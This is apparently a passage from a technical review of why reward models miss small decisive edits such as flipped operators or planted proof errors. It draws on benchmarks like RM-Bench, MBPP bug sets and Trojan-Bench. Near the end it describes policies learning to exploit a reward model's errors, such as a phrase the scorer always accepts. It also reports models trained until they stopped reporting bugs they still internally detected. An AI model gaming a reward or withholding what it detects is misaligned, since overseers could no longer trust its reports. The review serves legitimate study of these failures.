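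The team also built a case in which the true function and a much less sensitive one predicted the noisy data almost equally well. The transformers learned the less sensitive function. Adding a reward for sensitivity to the training loss let them learn the true function, but only when the reward's weight was in a narrow range. The effects required fairly high noise rates, which Peters and colleagues acknowledge may not occur in natural data.

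Preference data can contain a similar mismatch. If a labeler overlooks the `- 1` in the price loop, they judge the program as if it weren't there, but the reward model trains on their label paired with the actual code. If labelers miss the edit often enough, the model predicts their labels best by ignoring it.

### From bit strings to pretrained reward models

These theorems don't prove that a reward model will miss an off-by-one error. Hahn and Rofin analyze encoders, in which every position can draw on every other, while most current language models are decoders, in which a position draws only on earlier ones. The theorems also describe the loss around a solution, not how training reaches it.

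The guarantees can also be too loose to be useful at practical lengths. Implementations of layer normalization add a small constant, ε, to avoid dividing by zero. Kövér and colleagues prove that, with this constant, the effect of one flipped bit eventually falls in inverse proportion to the length of the input, which amounts to a K that falls as texts get longer. But their proof allows amplification of up to (1 + 1/√ε) raised to the number of layers. With ε at 0.00001, a common setting, and 32 layers, that is about 10⁸⁰, which is too large to usefully limit the effect of one token in any real text.

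Correctness also differs from parity in that its average sensitivity is low. Consider a function of 20 bits that equals 1 only when every bit is 1. At that string, any flip changes the answer, much as most random edits break a working program. Yet the function's average sensitivity is only about 0.00004, because almost every other string gives 0 and still gives 0 after a flip. Program correctness is similar, since nearly all token sequences are bad programs. Neither theorem therefore rules out a transformer that judges correctness. The practical problem is that a model can ignore the rare good strings and still be right almost everywhere, unless its training data come from near the points where a small edit changes correctness.

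Pretraining matters too, because the language model underneath a reward model has already learned many fine distinctions. Few works directly address how language models respond to small edits. One of them, *Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026), reports that minor edits and paraphrases of the context change next-token probabilities only modestly. This is weak evidence of a problem, because a good model should respond modestly to edits that preserve meaning, and decisive edits would need a separate test.

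The tendency to fill gaps smoothly is the part most likely to carry over to reward models, since preference data contain only a tiny share of all possible near-miss pairs. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) also reports signs of this tendency in ordinary text. On two collections of reviews labeled as positive or negative, transformers learned functions that became gradually more sensitive to small changes in the input during training. If reward models behave the same way, a short training run could end before they learn finer distinctions.

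### Too much sensitivity and too little

Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose to make a model err, distinguishes two kinds of error. A model is over-sensitive if it changes its judgment when an edit leaves the true answer the same, and over-invariant if it keeps its judgment when an edit changes the true answer. A reward model that misses the faulty price loop is over-invariant.

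*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) showed that image classifiers can miss changes that matter. Most early research had studied the opposite error, in which a classifier changes its answer after an imperceptible change to the pixels. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues built a classifier whose computation can run backward, from internal values to an image. They kept the values that determine one image's class scores, took all the other values from a second image, and ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second image but received exactly the first image's scores for all 1,000 classes. A similar attack on a standard classifier produced nearly identical scores.

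A simpler experiment shows how training can cause this. Jacobsen and colleagues added one pixel to images of handwritten digits, at a position that revealed the digit. A standard network trained on these images made no errors while the pixel was present, but its error rate rose to 73.8 percent when they removed it, although the digit was still there. When they used background textures instead of the pixel, the error rate reached 87.8 percent once the textures no longer matched the digits.

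Jacobsen and colleagues attribute much of this to cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. Once one feature predicts the labels, the loss does little to make the network use others. Reward models train on the two-class version of the same loss, so if length or tone already predicts most preferences, training does little to make the model use an operator or a sign. Their alternative loss discourages the network from leaving label information in values that the classifier ignores. In the reversible network, it reduced the error without the pixel from 57.1 to 34.7 percent.

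### Why correcting one error can worsen the other

A model that gives every input the same answer is never over-sensitive, but it misses every change that matters. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) uses this extreme case to show that stability alone is a poor goal.

The problem also affects accurate models. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies defenses that train a classifier to keep its answer constant within a fixed distance of each training image. Such a defense works only if no change within that distance alters the correct answer.

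The number of tokens changed doesn't reliably separate neutral edits to a program from harmful ones. In the function `largest`, which returns the largest number in a list, renaming the variable `best` changes four tokens and is neutral, while replacing `>` with `<` changes one token and breaks the function. A reward model that keeps its score constant when up to four tokens change will treat both edits as neutral. With a lower limit, it may react to the renaming, but it will still miss the reversed operator if it ignores even one-token changes. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a distance that always separates such edits correctly is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

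Researchers tested the trade-off on handwritten digits, altering images until people read them as different digits. One defended classifier came with a proof that it would stay at least 87 percent accurate if each pixel's brightness changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The proof assumed that such changes don't affect the correct label. On 50 images that one of the researchers altered by hand within this limit, the classifier agreed with human judges only 12 percent of the time.

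Other defended classifiers had the same weakness. On automatically altered images that had changed people's answers, an undefended network gave people's new answer 51 percent of the time, while five defended networks did so between 8 and 27 percent of the time. Training against larger changes made the weakness worse. Slightly rotating and shifting the training images, which doesn't change the digit, helped, but models defended against large changes still did worse than the undefended network.

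Handwritten digits are a simple case, and not every judge has to trade over-sensitivity against over-invariance. The trade-off arises when developers require stability under a distance measure that doesn't match the task. This suggests training reward models on both neutral edits with equal scores and decisive edits with different scores. Penalizing all changes in score would reduce over-sensitivity but increase over-invariance.

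### What smoother reward models give up

Some developers make reward models smoother on purpose. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) computes a score after every token and penalizes squared differences between neighboring scores, on the grounds that most tokens are filler. A plain penalty of this kind favors spreading a drop over many tokens. If one wrong sign should lower a proof's score by 3, an immediate drop adds 9 to the penalty, while ten drops of 0.3 add only 0.9 in total.

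The method avoids part of this problem. Each update holds the later score fixed and moves only the earlier one toward it, so each score becomes a forecast of the next. A forecast can still fall sharply when a decisive token appears. The paper still acknowledges a possible trade-off between smoothness and accuracy on informative tokens, which the method manages by adjusting the weight of the penalty.

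*TDRM* (2025) measures the smoothness of reward models that score a solution step by step, using a ratio much like the Lipschitz ratio. It divides the change in score between neighboring steps by a distance between the model's internal representations of them, then averages the results. Lower values mean a smoother model. But a model that gave every step the same score would get 0, the lowest possible value, while a justified drop in score after a one-symbol error raises the value, especially if the error barely changes the representation. The measure is therefore informative only alongside the model's accuracy on decisive edits.

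Both methods smooth scores along a single text. A model's scores can vary smoothly along a text without being similar for two complete texts that differ by one token, and vice versa.

### Activity cliffs in drug discovery

Chemists have measured a similar problem for years in activity cliffs, the sharp differences in potency between similar molecules. Potency is how strongly a molecule acts on a biological target such as a protein. The structure-activity landscape index (SALI) measures how steep a cliff is:

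SALI(A, B) = |activity(A) − activity(B)| / (1 − similarity(A, B)).

Chemical similarity runs from 0 to 1, and activity is usually on a logarithmic scale where one unit is a tenfold difference in potency. Dividing the difference in activity by one minus the similarity gives the Lipschitz ratio, with chemical dissimilarity in place of edit distance. For two molecules whose potency differs a hundredfold, the ratio is 2/0.1 = 20 at a similarity of 0.9 and 2/0.5 = 4 at a similarity of 0.5.

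*GraphCliff* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 methods of predicting potency on 30 targets. A molecule counted as a cliff compound if a very similar molecule differed from it at least tenfold in potency. Fifteen of the methods had larger errors on cliff compounds than on other molecules, and the other two were inaccurate on both.

| Method | Error on cliff compounds | Error on other compounds |
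|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine with chemical fingerprints | 0.751 | 0.629 |
| GraphCliff | 0.757 | 0.619 |
| LSTM, a recurrent network that reads molecules as text | 0.871 | 0.678 |
| GCN, a standard graph network | 0.974 | 0.892 |

The errors are root mean squares in logarithmic units. For the best two methods, cliffs raise the error by about a fifth, so prediction is harder but still possible. The support vector machine, a much older technique than the networks, does well because its fingerprints record which small substructures a molecule contains, so a local change to the molecule directly changes its fingerprint.

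Standard graph networks repeatedly combine information from neighboring atoms. Kim and colleagues found that this can give almost the same internal representation to two molecules that form an activity cliff, meaning that their structures are similar but their potencies differ sharply. GraphCliff preserves more local information. On one target, the distances between its representations correlated more strongly with differences in potency than those of the alternatives did, but the correlation was only 0.21.

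Dablander (2023), in *Investigating Graph Neural Networks and Classical Feature-Extraction Techniques*, tested nine models on three targets. The models often missed activity cliffs (pairs of similar molecules with very different potency) when the potency of both molecules was unknown. They detected substantially more when given the actual potency of one molecule. By analogy, a reward model might judge a small edit better if it could compare the output with a version of known quality.

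In *Predicting Activity Cliffs for Autonomous Medicinal Chemistry*, Cuccarese (2026) asked the narrower question of where on a molecule small changes will have the largest effects. The study used 25 million pairs of molecules that differ at a single position, covering 50 targets. Cuccarese adapted SALI by dividing each change in activity by the size of the larger substituted group plus one.

This adjustment reversed the ranking of methods. Ranking positions by the size of the rest of the molecule worked almost perfectly without the adjustment but did worse than chance with it. The rule had worked largely because positions on smaller cores tended to have larger substitutions in the data. A study of text edits could make the same mistake by treating the effects of large rewrites as evidence of sensitivity to small ones.

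Cuccarese's model ranked the most cliff-prone position first for 53 percent of molecules, compared with 27 percent by chance. Cuccarese credits features that describe the three-dimensional surroundings of each position, but these add little. On the study's ranking measure, the full model scored 0.910, a model using only the numbers of atoms and rings in the core scored 0.909, and a random order scored 0.839.

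Predicting what a change would do was much harder. The model's ranking of which types of change would matter most had a correlation of 0.27 with the true ranking, and −0.31 on unfamiliar molecular cores. Sensitive positions were about as likely to be ones where changes helped (29.2 percent) as ones where they hurt (29.0 percent). A reward model has to do this harder task. For example, it has to predict which last word makes a headline funny, not just that the last word often decides whether it is.

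### Sharp properties that networks learn well

Neural networks can learn sharp distinctions when few positions matter. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers on functions that depend on only a few bits of a longer string, including the parity of 4 bits out of 40, where flipping any of the four changes the answer. The transformers generalized almost perfectly, even when 10 percent of the training labels were wrong. Transformers also reliably learn majority, which is whether a string has more 1s than 0s, although about half of all single-bit flips change the answer near a tie. Reward models can learn to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point in a graph once and return to the start, even though one wrong link makes a route invalid.

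Intermediate steps can make even the parity of a whole string easy to learn. Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer to write down the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on. Each answer depends only on the previous answer and the next bit, so each step's sensitivity stays low however long the string is. The steepness that had grown with string length without these steps almost disappeared, even for strings of about 300 bits.

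Language models write programs one token at a time, and current models regularly produce long programs that run correctly. They could not do this if they generally ignored single operators and signs. A reward model that reads a whole program and immediately returns one number judges it without intermediate steps. If the model first writes out a line-by-line check, it can divide a highly sensitive judgment into simpler ones, provided that each line of the check is correct.

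## Tests of reward models on nearly identical outputs

A reward model can do well on ordinary comparisons and still miss small edits that make an output much better or worse, so tests for this weakness need examples that differ only by such edits. The method comes from research on language understanding. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) took examples from the test sets of ten datasets and had experts edit them by hand, usually so that the right answer changed. An original example and its edited versions form a contrast set.

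In one original example, an officer "followed a normal progression once she was picked" as an astronaut, and the model must identify which event came first. Replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order. A model that ignores this word gives the same answer both times, so it gets one of the two right. Its accuracy on the pair is 50 percent, but its consistency, the share of sets in which it gets every version right, is zero.

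| Task | Original test | Edited versions | Whole set right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews: positive or negative (IMDb) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| Questions that require counting or arithmetic (DROP) | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Statements about two photographs (NLVR2) | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| Which word a phrase belongs to (UD English) | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |

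On DROP, the model scored nearly 80 on the ordinary test but got only 39 percent of the sets entirely right. The rows aren't directly comparable, because a BoolQ set has about five edited versions and an IMDb set has one. The edited examples were not simply harder, since human scores fell by only 0.4 to 6.8 points on four datasets where Gardner and colleagues also tested people.

The last row of the table shows most clearly that a model was ignoring the edits. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the final phrase modifies "talks". If the sentence ends "with great urgency" instead, the final phrase modifies "demanded". If errors on the two versions were unrelated, a model with scores of 64.7 and 46.0 would get both right in about 30 percent of pairs (0.647 × 0.460). The actual figure was 17.3 percent. The model therefore tended to fail on one version when it succeeded on the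 other, as happens when a model favors the same word regardless of how the sentence ends.

These models date from 2020 or earlier, and current ones would do much better on most of the tasks. Low consistency proves that a model misses some decisive edits, but even a highly consistent model, old or new, may miss some, because experts can try only a few of the possible edits.

### Style and substance in RM-Bench

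The equivalent test for a reward model is to score both versions and check whether the better one gets the higher score. *RM-BENCH* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a model failing this test, using three short explanations of Schrödinger's cat. An 8-billion-parameter reward model gave a score of 4.48 to the correct explanation, which attributes the paradox to quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the explanation wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. Adding a seven-word remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised its score to 4.66.

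The model ranks the first two explanations correctly, but their scores differ by only 0.01, which gives the correct one a 50.2 percent chance of being preferred under the Bradley-Terry formula. The seven extra words changed the score 19 times as much as the factual error did and put a wrong answer in first place.

RM-Bench measures this interference with questions on chat, code, mathematics and safety, each with a right and a wrong answer. For chat, Liu and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to insert factual errors into its own correct answers, and people verified both versions. For code and mathematics, they sampled GPT-4o repeatedly and kept one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem. For safety, the choice is mostly between answering a request and refusing it.

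Only the chat pairs begin as small edits. The two answers in each code or mathematics pair are sampled separately, though from the same model, which removes differences between a strong model and a weak one. A low score on these pairs shows that a reward model can't tell correct work from incorrect work that looks similar, but not how it would respond to a single changed operator.

GPT-4o then rewrote the answers so that each came in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. Pairing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine pairs, which fall into three levels of difficulty.

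| Right answer | Wrong answer concise | Wrong answer detailed | Wrong answer detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In Hard pairings, the wrong answer has the style that reward models usually score higher. The model with the best overall accuracy in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0 percent on Easy pairings, 74.7 percent on Normal and 46.6 percent on Hard. Its Hard score was only 30.7 percent on code and 28.4 percent on mathematics. Random guessing would score 50 percent, so the model was rewarding style even when the answer was wrong.

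SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a chat model also used as a reward model, scored 69.4 percent on Hard pairings, higher than the 46.6 percent. It scored only 57.5 percent on Easy pairings, which suggests that it favored plainer answers. A high Hard score can reflect this bias, so all three scores are needed to distinguish a preference for style from attention to content.

A policy trained with DPO can act as a reward model by scoring an output on how much more probable it makes that output than its starting model does. This score adds up a contribution from every token, while an ordinary reward model produces one number at the end. In Liu and colleagues' study, DPO models beat ordinary reward models trained on the same comparisons by 2.0 to 5.3 points on all four datasets. But the DPO models did worse than the ordinary ones when the starting model's probabilities were left out, so scoring every token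 was not enough by itself to produce the advantage.

A reward model's accuracy on RM-Bench is also loosely related to the performance of policies trained with it. Across policies trained using PPO with four different reward models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.55 with performance on later tasks, compared with 0.21 for an earlier benchmark, RewardBench. With so few models, the result was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.07).

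### Removing a style bias does not add sensitivity

By 2026 developers had made reward models much less dependent on style. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, report that the most robust models on RM-Bench belong to a series whose developers curated 26 million preference pairs. Their own method, from September 2026, requires no new data. They trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model on about 75,000 pairs, then estimated how giving each pair more weight would change the model's loss on Easy, Normal and Hard pairings. They used these estimates to calculate weights that should raise the Easy loss and lower the Hard loss, and trained a new model with those weights. About 5 percent of pairs had negative weights, and for these the team swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

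| Domain | Easy, before → after | Normal, before → after | Hard, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90.5 → 65.5 | 73.2 → 74.3 | 29.9 → 65.9 |
| Mathematics | 88.7 → 77.3 | 60.6 → 58.4 | 21.4 → 35.2 |
| Code | 73.0 → 73.2 | 52.2 → 52.9 | 29.1 → 29.4 |
| All domains | 87.6 → 73.6 | 70.6 → 69.1 | 42.4 → 56.6 |

Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points and Easy accuracy fell by 14.0, so the overall average barely changed. Normal accuracy is the most informative measure because both answers have the same style and differ only in content. It hardly changed in these three domains. In chat, the new model no longer favored either style, but it was no better at finding the factual error.

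The code results show how much style bias can remain after reweighting. If a right answer's lead in score is normally distributed, with separate contributions from content and style, the results before reweighting imply that a more elaborate style shifted the score about ten times as much as correctness did (0.58 standard deviations against 0.06). After reweighting, the ratio was still about eight. Debiasing had little to uncover because the model, with a normal accuracy of 53 percent, could barely tell working programs from broken ones to begin with.

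Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to choose the weights and to measure the result, so the gain on Hard pairings is partly a fit to the benchmark. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, which has different questions, fell by 1.4 points. On harmless requests that sound alarming, the method also lowered Easy accuracy from 96.3 to 52.2 percent. The right response to such a request is a full answer and the wrong one is a short refusal, so weakening the preference for length raised the refusals' scores relative to the full answers. The team traced much of this drop to a small group of training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal.

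### Single-site bugs in programs

Directly testing a reward model's sensitivity to small code edits requires programs that differ in one place. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, built such programs from MBPP, a set of 974 short Python problems with reference solutions. Each edit, made automatically, changed one place in a solution by swapping an operator, shifting a number or index by one, or dropping a condition. They kept an edit only if the new program failed at least one hidden test, which left 7,358 bugs in solutions to 726 problems and no neutral edits.

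One solution computes a term of an arithmetic progression as `a + (n - 1) * d`. The buggy version subtracts 2 instead of 1. With a starting value of 1 and a step of 2, the correct program returns 9 for the fifth term and the buggy one returns 7. If the step is 0, both return 1, so someone who suspects a bug still needs to choose an input that exposes it.

In the study, a model receives a problem description and one program, and answers that the program is either correct or buggy. If it answers "buggy", it must also supply an input on which the program fails. Another program then runs both versions of the program on this input and accepts the claim only if their results differ.

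Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small code model, correctly classified 62 percent of held-out buggy programs and 71 percent of correct ones. Only 61 percent of the inputs it supplied exposed the bug. Multiplying 62 percent by 61 percent suggests that it could demonstrate the bug in roughly 38 percent of buggy programs. This is only an estimate, because the study measured verdicts on the model's most likely answers and inputs on randomly sampled ones. It still shows how much verdicts alone can overstate the number of bugs a model has found, since some correct verdicts are lucky guesses.

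Because the study required an input with every "buggy" verdict, these figures show only how the requirement interacts with reward, not whether it made the models better at spotting bugs. Bottman and Oblomkov trained the model further with GRPO, giving a fixed reward of 0.3 for answering "correct" on any program, whether or not the answer was right. A "buggy" answer earned a reward only if its input worked. They withheld tests from the "correct" verdicts so that each buggy program would stand in for one whose bug the available tests miss.

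The outcome depended on how the expected reward for supplying an input compared with the sure reward for answering "correct". The expected reward is the reward for a working input multiplied by the chance that an input works. That chance was 73.5 percent at the start of this training. The runs in the table lasted 100 steps.

| Expected reward for "buggy", as a multiple of the sure reward | Buggy programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct |
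|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 66% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% |
| 2.00 | 74% | 79% |
| 3.00 | 93% | 45% |

At a ratio of 0.95, the model stopped reporting bugs within 20 steps. At a ratio of 3, it also reported bugs in most correct programs. Only the run at a ratio of 2 improved detection without much loss on correct programs, and the share of inputs that worked rose from 73 to 80 percent. Each row after the first comes from a single run, but a second model, Phi-3.5-mini, showed the same pattern.

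A control experiment isolated the effect of checking the evidence, using logic puzzles in which a model decides whether a goal follows from given facts and rules. Replacing one element of one rule makes a solvable puzzle unsolvable, so these puzzles also form near-miss pairs. As evidence that a puzzle is unsolvable, the model lists everything that does follow. In some runs a program checked this list before giving the reward, and in others the reward was random, with the same average at the start. At a ratio of 0.95, all four models whose lists were checked recovered from an early decline and ended up recognizing 68 to 85 percent of unsolvable puzzles, while all four models with random rewards ended at 1 percent or less.

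The puzzles also show that a model can register an edit and still give the wrong verdict. After some models had stopped answering "unsolvable", the team applied a simple classifier to their internal activations. The classifier had learned to separate solvable from unsolvable puzzles before the training, and it still ranked a random solvable puzzle above a random unsolvable one 92 to 99 percent of the time. The models still encoded the distinction, but training on the reward had stopped them from reporting it.

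### Errors planted in olympiad proofs

No program can settle whether a written proof contains an error, so tests rely on expert graders. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took reference solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) and planted errors in them, such as imprecise notation or a lemma used without justification. They chose errors that should lose a set number of points under the official-style marking schemes. Their dataset, Trojan-Bench, contains 48 solutions with human grades from 0 to 7.

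The main measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which compares two sets of grades and penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size, so a difference of three points counts nine times as much as a difference of one. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. A grader who gave every solution a 7 would get 0. Two experts reached 0.76. Their grades were identical for 58 percent of the solutions and within one point for 85 percent.

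Every language model scored below 0.70, even with a reference solution and marking scheme. With only the problem and the proof, the best model scored 0.53. A reference lets the grader do part of the task by looking for differences between two texts instead of working out what a valid proof would need. Some small models did worse with the extra material because they failed to follow the reference and invented content instead.

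Most of the models that Ospanov and colleagues examined closely were too generous. With a reference and a majority vote over 16 attempts, Gemini 3 Pro graded 1.4 points too high on average and Kimi K2.5 graded 2.2 points too high, as would be expected if a grader overlooks planted errors. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was slightly too strict. Its typical error was about twice the experts' (2.1 points against 1.1), although its kappa was close to theirs (0.64 against 0.76). These models are older than the strongest current ones, and the sample was small, with 48 solutions to six problems.

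Using the same model better closes some of the gap. An earlier study, ProofGrader, examined how the choice of model, marking scheme and reference affects agreement with experts, and its prompt is the baseline here. Ospanov and colleagues instead had a model argue for each possible grade, then repeatedly judge how fair the arguments were, with more attempts on the promising grades. Kappa rose from 0.46 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.41 to 0.57 for Qwen3.5-27B, but stayed at 0.66 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

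### How the form of a proof affects the result

Models look much better when they only have to accept or reject a proof. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested six models on olympiad proofs that language models had written and people had graded. The six models scored between 76.6 and 87.7 percent on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on correct and incorrect proofs, so guessing gives 50 percent. The incorrect proofs contain whatever mistakes the language models made, so many are probably far from valid, and a judge can reject them without finding one subtle flaw.

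Small models lagged mainly because they accepted flawed proofs at a rate 13.3 points higher than frontier models did. On average, the two groups' rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points. Naik and colleagues describe two ways a model came to accept a flawed proof. Sometimes it repeated the flawed step in its own review and approved it. At other times it supplied a missing argument itself, then judged the proof as if the argument had been there.

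One prompt made use of this second habit by telling the model to repair the proof and to reject it if the repair was more than trivial. With 12 specialized prompts together, one small model found nearly all of 140 known errors, but with the strictest single prompt it found only 108. However, such prompts also caused up to 37 percent of correct proofs to be rejected. Combining general and specialized prompts in a vote gave a better balance and raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B on one dataset from 75.5 to 85.2 percent. The model was evidently better at detecting errors than its results with a single general prompt showed.

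Formal notation removes much of the ambiguity that these judges face. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) introduces ProofGrid, a set of tests written in a small language for logical deduction whose rules fit in a short prompt. The tasks include writing proofs, checking them and filling in missing parts. A program determines which steps are valid, and the problems need no mathematical knowledge beyond the rules. The strongest models do well on several of the basic tasks, but the hardest tasks remain unsolved.

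A model can do well on formal proofs and poorly on Trojan-Bench. If the sign of one step is reversed in a formal proof that x³ < x when 0 < x < 1, the step breaks a rule and the proof fails. An olympiad grader must also decide whether the slip is obvious, whether the rest of the argument still holds and how many points to deduct, so a model can notice the reversed sign and still differ from the experts' score by two points. A formal checker also treats any missing step as an error, while a reader of ordinary prose has to judge whether the gap is acceptable.

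Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found that models often write proofs containing invalid steps that the same models reject when shown those steps alone. This happened even with the best models. The finding suggests that the length of the surrounding argument, as well as the size of the error, makes a false step hard to catch. It also supports checking proofs one step at a time.

### Training on near-miss pairs

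If reward models miss decisive edits because their training data contain so few, the obvious remedy is to add more. Crome, a method that Srivastava, Singh and colleagues published in 2025, adds two kinds of artificial pairs. To reduce over-invariance, a language model changes an answer in one respect that matters, such as factual accuracy, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. To reduce over-sensitivity, the reward model also trains on pairs of answers that differ mainly in ways that don't matter, and learns to treat them as ties. Crome improved average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4 percent.

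Some evidence suggests that training against over-sensitivity carries over to edits outside the training data. For reWordBench, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues rewrote RewardBench questions and answers in ways that shouldn't affect which answer is better, and the accuracy of leading reward models dropped substantially. They then trained a reward model to give similar scores to paraphrases, and it also became more stable under other kinds of rewriting. However, these edits were neutral, so the result doesn't show generalization across decisive edits.

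The gains on decisive edits are clear, but the test data are similar to the training data. In the MBPP study, Bottman and Oblomkov fine-tuned the small code model on 1,059 correct and buggy programs, giving each buggy program with an input that exposes the bug. This fine-tuning improved the model before its GRPO training.

| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
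| Buggy programs called buggy | 62% | 66% |
| Correct programs called correct | 71% | 80% |
| Supplied inputs that expose the bug | 61% | 73.5% |

The share of bugs detected improved least. The model mostly became less likely to flag correct programs as buggy and better at supporting its claims when it did report a bug. The test problems were new to the model, but the bugs came from the same list of operator swaps, shifted numbers and dropped conditions as the training bugs. The result therefore shows transfer to new programs, but not whether the model would do better on other kinds of bugs, such as those caused by misunderstanding the specification.

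A small transformer can evidently learn a sharp distinction in a narrow domain, such as logic puzzles, when its training data consist almost entirely of examples of that distinction. After fine-tuning on pairs that differ in one element, and further training at a ratio of 1.07 with checked evidence, a 3-billion-parameter model recognized 94 to 96 percent of unsolvable puzzles. In the run that scored 94 percent, it also answered every solvable puzzle correctly.

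Fine-tuning on proofs with planted errors greatly changed the grades that models gave, though less of the change came from finding errors than readers might infer from the headline figures. Ospanov and colleagues automated their procedure by having Claude Opus 4.6 plant errors in solutions from four competitions, then criticize and revise its own work. In an audit of 50 of these solutions, the intended grade was within one point of the experts' grade for 83 percent. The researchers then fine-tuned two Qwen models on the collection and tested them on synthetic solutions of the same kind, with extended reasoning turned off.

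| Model and setting | Kappa, before → after | Typical error in points, before → after | Average excess in grade, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, with reference | 0.02 → 0.35 | 4.00 → 2.08 | 3.23 → 0.27 |
| 27B, with reference | 0.36 → 0.47 | 2.98 → 2.10 | 1.54 → 0.77 |
| 9B, without reference | 0.06 → 0.07 | 2.52 → 2.40 | 0.63 → 0.39 |
| 27B, without reference | −0.11 → 0.06 | 4.12 → 2.50 | −3.40 → 0.21 |

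With a reference, the smaller model's typical error fell by almost half. Learning to grade less generously could account for most of this improvement, because the model had been giving grades 3.23 points too high on average, and subtracting that amount from every grade would alone have cut the error from 4.00 to about 2.36. The rise in kappa shows that the model also became better at ranking solutions. Without a reference, both models' agreement stayed close to chance, so they had not learned to find errors in an unfamiliar proof on their own.

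A stricter test would leave whole categories of error out of training and then test the model on them. A code model could be trained on swapped operators and shifted numbers and tested on dropped conditions. A proof grader could be trained on false calculations and tested on unjustified lemmas. None of the results on decisive edits described here comes from such a test. This matters when a reward model is used to train a policy, because the policy can produce kinds of error that nobody thought to include in the reward model's training data.

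## How optimization finds and uses a reward model's errors

Suppose 1 percent of the outputs that a policy samples are good, and a scorer accepts 90 percent of good outputs and 5 percent of bad ones. Of 1,000 outputs, 10 are good, and 9 of those pass. About 50 of the 990 bad ones also pass, so only about 15 percent of the accepted outputs are good. If g is the share of good outputs, the share of accepted outputs that are good is

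g × TPR / (g × TPR + (1 − g) × FPR),

where the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good outputs that the scorer accepts and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad outputs that it accepts.

The false positive rate depends on which kinds of bad outputs the policy produces. Suppose the scorer rejects every plainly bad output but accepts half of the near misses. If near misses make up 10 percent of the bad outputs, the false positive rate is 5 percent. A better policy might produce ten times as many good outputs, but near misses might also make up 60 percent of its bad outputs, raising the false positive rate to 30 percent. Only 25 percent of accepted outputs would then be good, compared with 67 percent if the false positive rate had stayed at 5 percent.

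*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers. In one of these studies, a language model judged answers without a reference solution, and the share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 68 to 17 percent as the model writing the answers got stronger.

### Random and exploitable errors

A policy can still learn when few of the accepted outputs are good. If it learns in each round to reproduce exactly the mix of outputs that the scorer accepted, and the rates above stay the same, the odds of a good output grow by a factor of 0.90/0.05 = 18 per round.

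A reward model's error rates stay the same during training if its errors are random, meaning that the chance of an error depends only on whether the output is good. An exploitable error is tied to a feature that the policy can learn to produce. Suppose that 1 percent of all outputs are bad but contain a phrase that the reward model always accepts, and that it accepts only 4 percent of the other bad outputs. The overall false positive rate starts at about 5 percent, but it can rise during training as the policy learns to produce the phrase.

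| Round | Good outputs, random errors | Good outputs, exploitable phrase | Bad outputs with the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 15% | 15% | 17% |
| 2 | 77% | 41% | 51% |
| 3 | 98% | 42% | 58% |
| 10 | 100% | 26% | 74% |

The two cases look the same after one round. But the scorer accepts the phrase slightly more often than good work, so further training favors the phrase. Measuring the scorer's error rates before training could not have distinguished the two cases.

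### When J predicts the outcome

A single number summarizes random errors:

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate,

where the false negative rate is the share of good outputs that the scorer rejects. In the example, J is 1 − 0.05 − 0.10 = 0.85. If accepted outputs receive a reward of 1 and rejected ones 0, J is the difference between the average reward of a good output and that of a bad one. At J = 0 the reward carries no information about quality, and below 0 it favors bad outputs.

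Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means for GRPO. In the simplest version of their model, the share b of bad outputs for a prompt changes at a rate proportional to

−(J/s) × b² × (1 − b)²,

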